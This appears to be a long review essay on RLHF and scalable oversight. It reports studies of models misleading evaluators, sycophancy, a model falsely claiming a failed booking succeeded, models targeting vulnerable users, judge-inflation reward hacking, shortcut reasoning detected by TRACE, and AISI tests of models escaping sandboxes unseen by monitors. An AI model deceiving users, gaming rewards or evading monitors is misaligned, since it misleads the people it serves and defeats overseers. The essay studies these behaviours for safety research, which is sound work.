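Chandna and colleagues also write that the paper never mentions the missing or shortened stories. This is not quite right for the reward models, because a table in the Wen and colleagues appendix lists their inputs without a story. It lists the question, the options, and the answer with its argument for the task-specific reward model, and a prompt and two answers for the general one. But the table also leaves the story out of the policy's inputs, although the code gave the policy a shortened one, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand. The paper does not disclose the shortening anywhere, and nothing in the main text indicates that the reward models' stories were missing.

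In the LessWrong version, the original team replies collectively that flawed supervision was part of the design, because the study was a "model organism", an artificial case built to study a problem. They say they did not intend deception and did not prompt for it, finetune on it or explicitly reward it. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, as some earlier oversight experiments had done. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They describe intention as a spectrum and accept that people may draw the line in different places.

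The point about intention is reasonable. Many ordinary rewards can be hacked, and using one is different from asking a model to lie. The defence of the missing story is weaker. Judges in the earlier debate experiments had help that this reward model lacked, including opposing arguments and a tool that verified quotations. The study's own evaluators did have the story, though only for three minutes. The paper contrasts its approach with deliberately artificial studies, so it should have said plainly that its policy usually could not know the answer.

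### What survives for each task

Nobody has disputed the human measurements for question answering. People accepted more wrong answers from these RLHF-trained models, and the persuasive habits carried over from a reward model to people the policy had never trained on. The experiment supports the claim that training can produce arguments that fool people when the policy usually cannot find the answer and the reward cannot check it. It does not establish that standard RLHF does this, and the rise of about 24 points is not a reliable estimate for other systems.

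The programming result is better supported. Its reward came from running tests, so a missing story could not affect it, and the tests' resemblance to evaluators' own checks was measured. The training code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the challengers did not retrain these models, and in the LessWrong version they say they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect.

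The experiment also had only ten evaluators, and its reward was a hand-made substitute for human approval, so this was not RLHF in the usual sense. Part of the result is unsurprising, since a model trained to write programs that pass two easy tests will often write programs that pass an evaluator's easy tests too. The finding is best read as a warning that training against weak checks can produce wrong programs that look right to people who check in the same way.

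### Does human approval reward agreement?

Most of the newer evidence concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. It is a simpler way to win approval than constructing a false argument, but the mechanism is similar. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with probability p. For light training, the change in that probability is approximately

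$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where the two r terms are the average rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them, and β is again the strength of the drift penalty. Sycophancy grows if agreement earns more on average. If the model almost never agrees to begin with, p(1 − p) is close to zero and training has little to amplify. Under heavier training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can matter more than the averages.

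The team tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

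However, human preferences do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable response led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and by 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

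Chatbot Arena, the source of the general reward in the 2024 study, had a worrying exception when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap in favor of the more agreeable response was then 23.4 points. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, so annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The choice of judges and their instructions seems to matter a great deal. The researchers did not train models on these comparisons, so the results show only what a model might learn from them.

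Not all sycophancy comes from training on human preferences, either. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user before a question, all 14 models they tested became more likely to agree inappropriately, by an average of 7 percentage points.

### Deployed models and users who learn the outcome

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but trial users liked the model, so OpenAI released it. It began withdrawing the update three days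 after completing the rollout.

This shows that approval can mislead developers as well as users. But the update changed several things at once, including memory, and OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment. The ratings also came from users judging their own conversations, whereas annotators in the 2024 study judged whether answers were correct.

Experiments with simulated users better isolate the effect of user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise and encourage them while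 treating everyone else normally. Filtering the training data with another model sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiments show what such feedback can teach a model but don't measure how common the behaviour is. Micah Carroll also co-wrote the challenge to He He's 2024 study.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four vaguer kinds of misleading language, including empty rhetoric and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression). After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating. In a simulated marketplace, all four kinds became more common.

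*RLHS* (2025) reports a newer human study that also used a marketplace but let some participants learn the outcomes. For each scenario, ten people used a model trained with ordinary RLHF and ten used one trained on feedback that took simulated later outcomes into account. The ordinary model scored marginally higher on immediate satisfaction, but satisfaction with it fell sharply once people saw the consequences (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). Their first ratings were a poor guide to the quality of the advice. This result supports the general concern with evidence from real people. However, the study measured regret about advice rather than the ability to spot a wrong answer, so it cannot replace a repeat of the 2024 human study with the training corrected.

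## What could replace human judgement when people cannot check the answer?

In the 2024 study, human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. Scalable oversight must also cover tasks that people could not check even with unlimited time. Papers co-authored by He He test three substitutes for human judgement: a second language model, which labels fit together according to the model itself, and how much reasoning a model needs before it can get the reward.

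### A language model as the judge

Developers often have one language model rate another's work. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested what happens when a model keeps revising an essay to satisfy such a judge. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. After five rounds, people with a background in the humanities scored every draft by the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

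With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores levelled off and then fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Nobody trained the model during the experiment, so reward hacking can arise from the exchange alone.

The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and they diverged further when that number rose from one to three. When the two saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. A judge that read each essay without seeing earlier rounds stayed close to the human scores. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and human ratings of its later drafts went up.

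A judge that sees each draft without the earlier ones therefore looks like an easy improvement. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model share blind spots, but they did not try a different model as judge. They also noticed the problem only because people can rate essays. On a task that people cannot assess, there would be no human score to compare with the judge's.

### Labels that fit together

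*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train a model without a judge. Researchers at Anthropic led the project, and He was a co-author. The paper's premise is that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truth and harmlessness, so developers only need to draw them out. (The persona hypothesis is one account of how a model might acquire a concept of truth.) The method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), takes unlabelled examples and searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model, which developers then finetune on those labels.

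The paper illustrates the idea with four statements, each of which needs the label True or False:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

There are 16 ways to label the four statements True or False. Logical consistency rules out 12 of them, because statements 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do 3 and 4. I(D) counts the inconsistent pairs in a labelled dataset D, so it equals 2 if all four statements are labelled True.

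Mutual predictability decides among the four labellings that remain. ICM hides one label, shows the model the other examples with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples})$$

Suppose statement 2 is True, so honesty is the more harmless option. The model then predicts that statement 4 is True as well. A labelling that marks both honesty and hacking the tests as more harmless follows no obvious pattern, so its labels are hard to predict from one another. Marking both lying and hacking as more harmless does follow a pattern, but it conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The best labelling is therefore False, True, False, True.

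The full score combines the two terms:

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D)$$

The number α sets how much predictability counts. Without I(D), ICM could give every example the same label, which would make each label easy to predict. But I(D) is too weak to prevent contradictions by itself, because with α at its usual starting value of 50, a gain of 0.02 in P(D) outweighs one inconsistent pair. The search therefore also repairs contradictions directly.

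With thousands of examples, no computer could try every labelling. ICM builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled, and chooses the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent combination for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest U.
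4. It accepts the change if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that drops as the search goes on.

Suppose statement 1 starts as True. When the search reaches statement 2 and the model rates True as more likely for that one too, the two labels clash, and step 3 can change statement 1 to False. Step 4 lets the search accept some changes that lower U early on, so that it does not get stuck. With the paper's settings, it accepts a drop of 5 in U about 61% of the time at the first iteration, but about 1% after 2,500 iterations. Even when the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

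### How ICM compares with human labels

The team finetuned Llama 3 models on ICM's labels and on labels from other sources, then measured their accuracy on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (reference) | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (reference) | 81.9% |
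| Which response is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowd workers) | 65.2% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (reference) | 77.0% |

The blog task comes closest to the situation ICM is meant for, because people were right only about 60% of the time. ICM still drew out the model's ability nearly as well as training on the real answers did.

The other rows are harder to interpret. Each Alpaca training label came from a single crowd worker, while the test answers were majority votes of four people, so ICM beat cheap, noisy labels rather than careful human judgement. On TruthfulQA, labels that merely followed telltale wording in the answers would also be coherent.

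The team also made label sets with the same accuracy as ICM's but with random mistakes. Models trained on these did worse. ICM's mistakes therefore seem to follow patterns that are natural to the model, which helps on a benchmark. This could be a disadvantage if the labels are used to train a reward model, because the policy in the Sudoku experiment exploited consistent errors.

Wen and colleagues trained a reward model this way. They used a variant of ICM to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, then used the resulting reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a second assistant with a reward model built on production-grade human labels. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the ICM assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

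These scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus. Wen and colleagues do not report having people check whether the ICM assistant's answers were correct or merely convincing. When they tested the two Claude 4 Sonnet reward models directly, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then had the model judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned linked a poem's quality to the sun. They acknowledge that people therefore still have to describe the concept they want and check that the model can apply it.

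### When the most coherent pattern is not the truth

The poem test shows what happens when the model has no reason to find the intended concept. It is harder to notice when the model finds a different concept instead. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looked for such failures. Fabien Roger of Anthropic co-wrote both this paper and the one on ICM.

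They replaced ICM with a similar method that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples, then relabels them over several rounds with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested linear probes, some trained without labels and others on easy labelled examples.

**These methods can fail when another feature of the text stands out more than truth.** In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem, and the researchers added a remark that a professor favoured one of the two, picked at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Odd punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. When the researchers asked which of a set of real political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly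 every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. ICM's consistency rules would not obviously prevent this, since a model can choose the professor's answer every time without contradicting itself.

**The data are unbalanced.** The next task was to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on examples that were 99% or 100% safe. The only method to exceed an AUC of 0.75 was a probe trained instead on simple labelled statements about which number is larger, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. On maths problems, though, some probes did as well or better when every solution in the training data was wrong.

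**Some questions have no clear answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions. A good method would be confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. On their measure, 50% means the scores for the two kinds of statement look alike, and a value near 100% means the confidence is nearly all about the maths. Every method without full supervision scored below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUC above 0.8. The researchers concede that this mixture is unrealistic.

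The first result is the most worrying for oversight, because real questions often include a hint about what some authority or group believes. People would use these methods mainly where they have no correct labels, so a failure could go unnoticed until it caused harm.

### When coherence should work

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of when coherent answers are likely to be correct. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set:

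$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 p(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

In their example, a model is asked which sauce someone puts on burgers and which on fries. It assigns 30% probability to mayonnaise on both, and 17.5% to each of four combinations without mayonnaise. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, although another sauce is more likely for each food separately (35% against 30%). ICM is similar to this approach, but it predicts each label from all the others, while χ predicts each answer only from those before it.

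Their main theorem concerns a learner that has some correct labels and uses coherence to choose among the answers that fit them. The lower bound they prove on its worst-case accuracy is highest when the pretrained model's probabilities are closest to those of the process that produces the correct answers. ICM should therefore work best on subjects that the training text covers well and mostly accurately. It should do badly on questions far from that text, or where the text repeats a common mistake.

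The theorem doesn't fully cover ICM, which uses no labels beyond what the model absorbed in pretraining. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture that coherence alone can achieve the same thing. They also note that a method with the best worst-case bound may not be best in typical cases.

Their experiments suggest that searching for coherent answers for too long can make them worse. Over 40 rounds, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on maths problems rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, but runs peaked at an average of 45.9%, around round 20. Part of that difference comes from picking each run's luckiest round. Still, the researchers sometimes saw answers become unnatural after many rounds, and they recommend stopping early. Developers need some measure of quality to know when to stop, but they lack one on tasks that nobody can check.

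In a more encouraging experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and, on instruction, deceptive ones. When a tiny judge model rated the solutions directly, it gave the deceptive ones higher scores. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers used the same model to measure how well each solution fitted with others on related problems. The deception was intentional (I-Sophistry), so the result may not carry over to unplanned deception.

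### Measuring how much reasoning a model needs

A model can also exploit a flaw in its reward and write a plausible chain of thought that never mentions the flaw. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), Wang, Joshi and colleagues, including He as a senior author, propose a method called TRACE to detect this by measuring how much of the reasoning the model needed.

In one experiment, the prompt for each maths problem contained the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. A model can copy that number and still write a page of plausible working. TRACE cuts off the chain of thought at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. A model scores about 0.1 if it cannot earn the reward until the last tenth of its reasoning, and about 0.9 if it can earn it after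 the first tenth.

Early success suggests a shortcut because a model usually exploits a loophole when that is easier than solving the problem. If the model could give the rewarded answer near the start of its reasoning, the rest of the reasoning did not produce that answer. TRACE flags a response if it scores higher than the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

The team compared TRACE with monitors, which are language models that read the whole chain of thought and look for signs of cheating. They planted two types of loophole: answers leaked in the prompt and flaws in the grading, such as a grader that accepted any negative number. To find out which responses relied on a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model still succeeded.

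For a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor. In programming, TRACE reached 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1. TRACE still scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only about a quarter of the training problems had leaked answers. It could also help developers find unknown loopholes. When the researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, the model identified the problem IDs as the leak.

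The monitors did much better when the model had to do some calculation to use the leaked answer, because it then wrote the calculation down. Written reasoning is therefore most informative when a model needs it to complete the task.

TRACE has several limits. The planted loopholes were simpler than those in real training data. The threshold also relies on the model being honest at the start, so TRACE will miss more shortcuts if the model was already taking them. Wang and colleagues expect the score to become less reliable if developers use it as a training signal. Finally, the earlier work on provisional answers found that reasoning models often continue after reaching the right answer, so a model may reach an answer early without having taken a shortcut.

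TRACE also needs a reward to measure. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead records how early a model settles on its own final answer. On 50 maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter model typically settled after 73% of its reasoning when it had no hint, but after only 3% when the prompt gave the answer away. The measure separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.878. However, this was an easy test, because the prompt still contained the hint whenever the researchers asked for an early answer.

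### When models stop needing to write their reasoning down

TRACE works only if a model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. If it doesn't have to, an honest model will also succeed when its reasoning is cut off at the earliest point. Recent evidence suggests that models are increasingly able to solve problems without writing out their reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some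 are weakening faster than the institute expected.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model like this could answer many ordinary maths problems at TRACE's first cut without any shortcut, so a high score would be weak evidence that it had used one. TRACE might still work on harder problems, but Wang and colleagues tested it only on much smaller models.

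AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test does not show how often models do this without being told to.

Watching a model's actions instead is only a partial answer. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitors are still useful but sees no sign that the decline in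 their effectiveness will reverse by itself.
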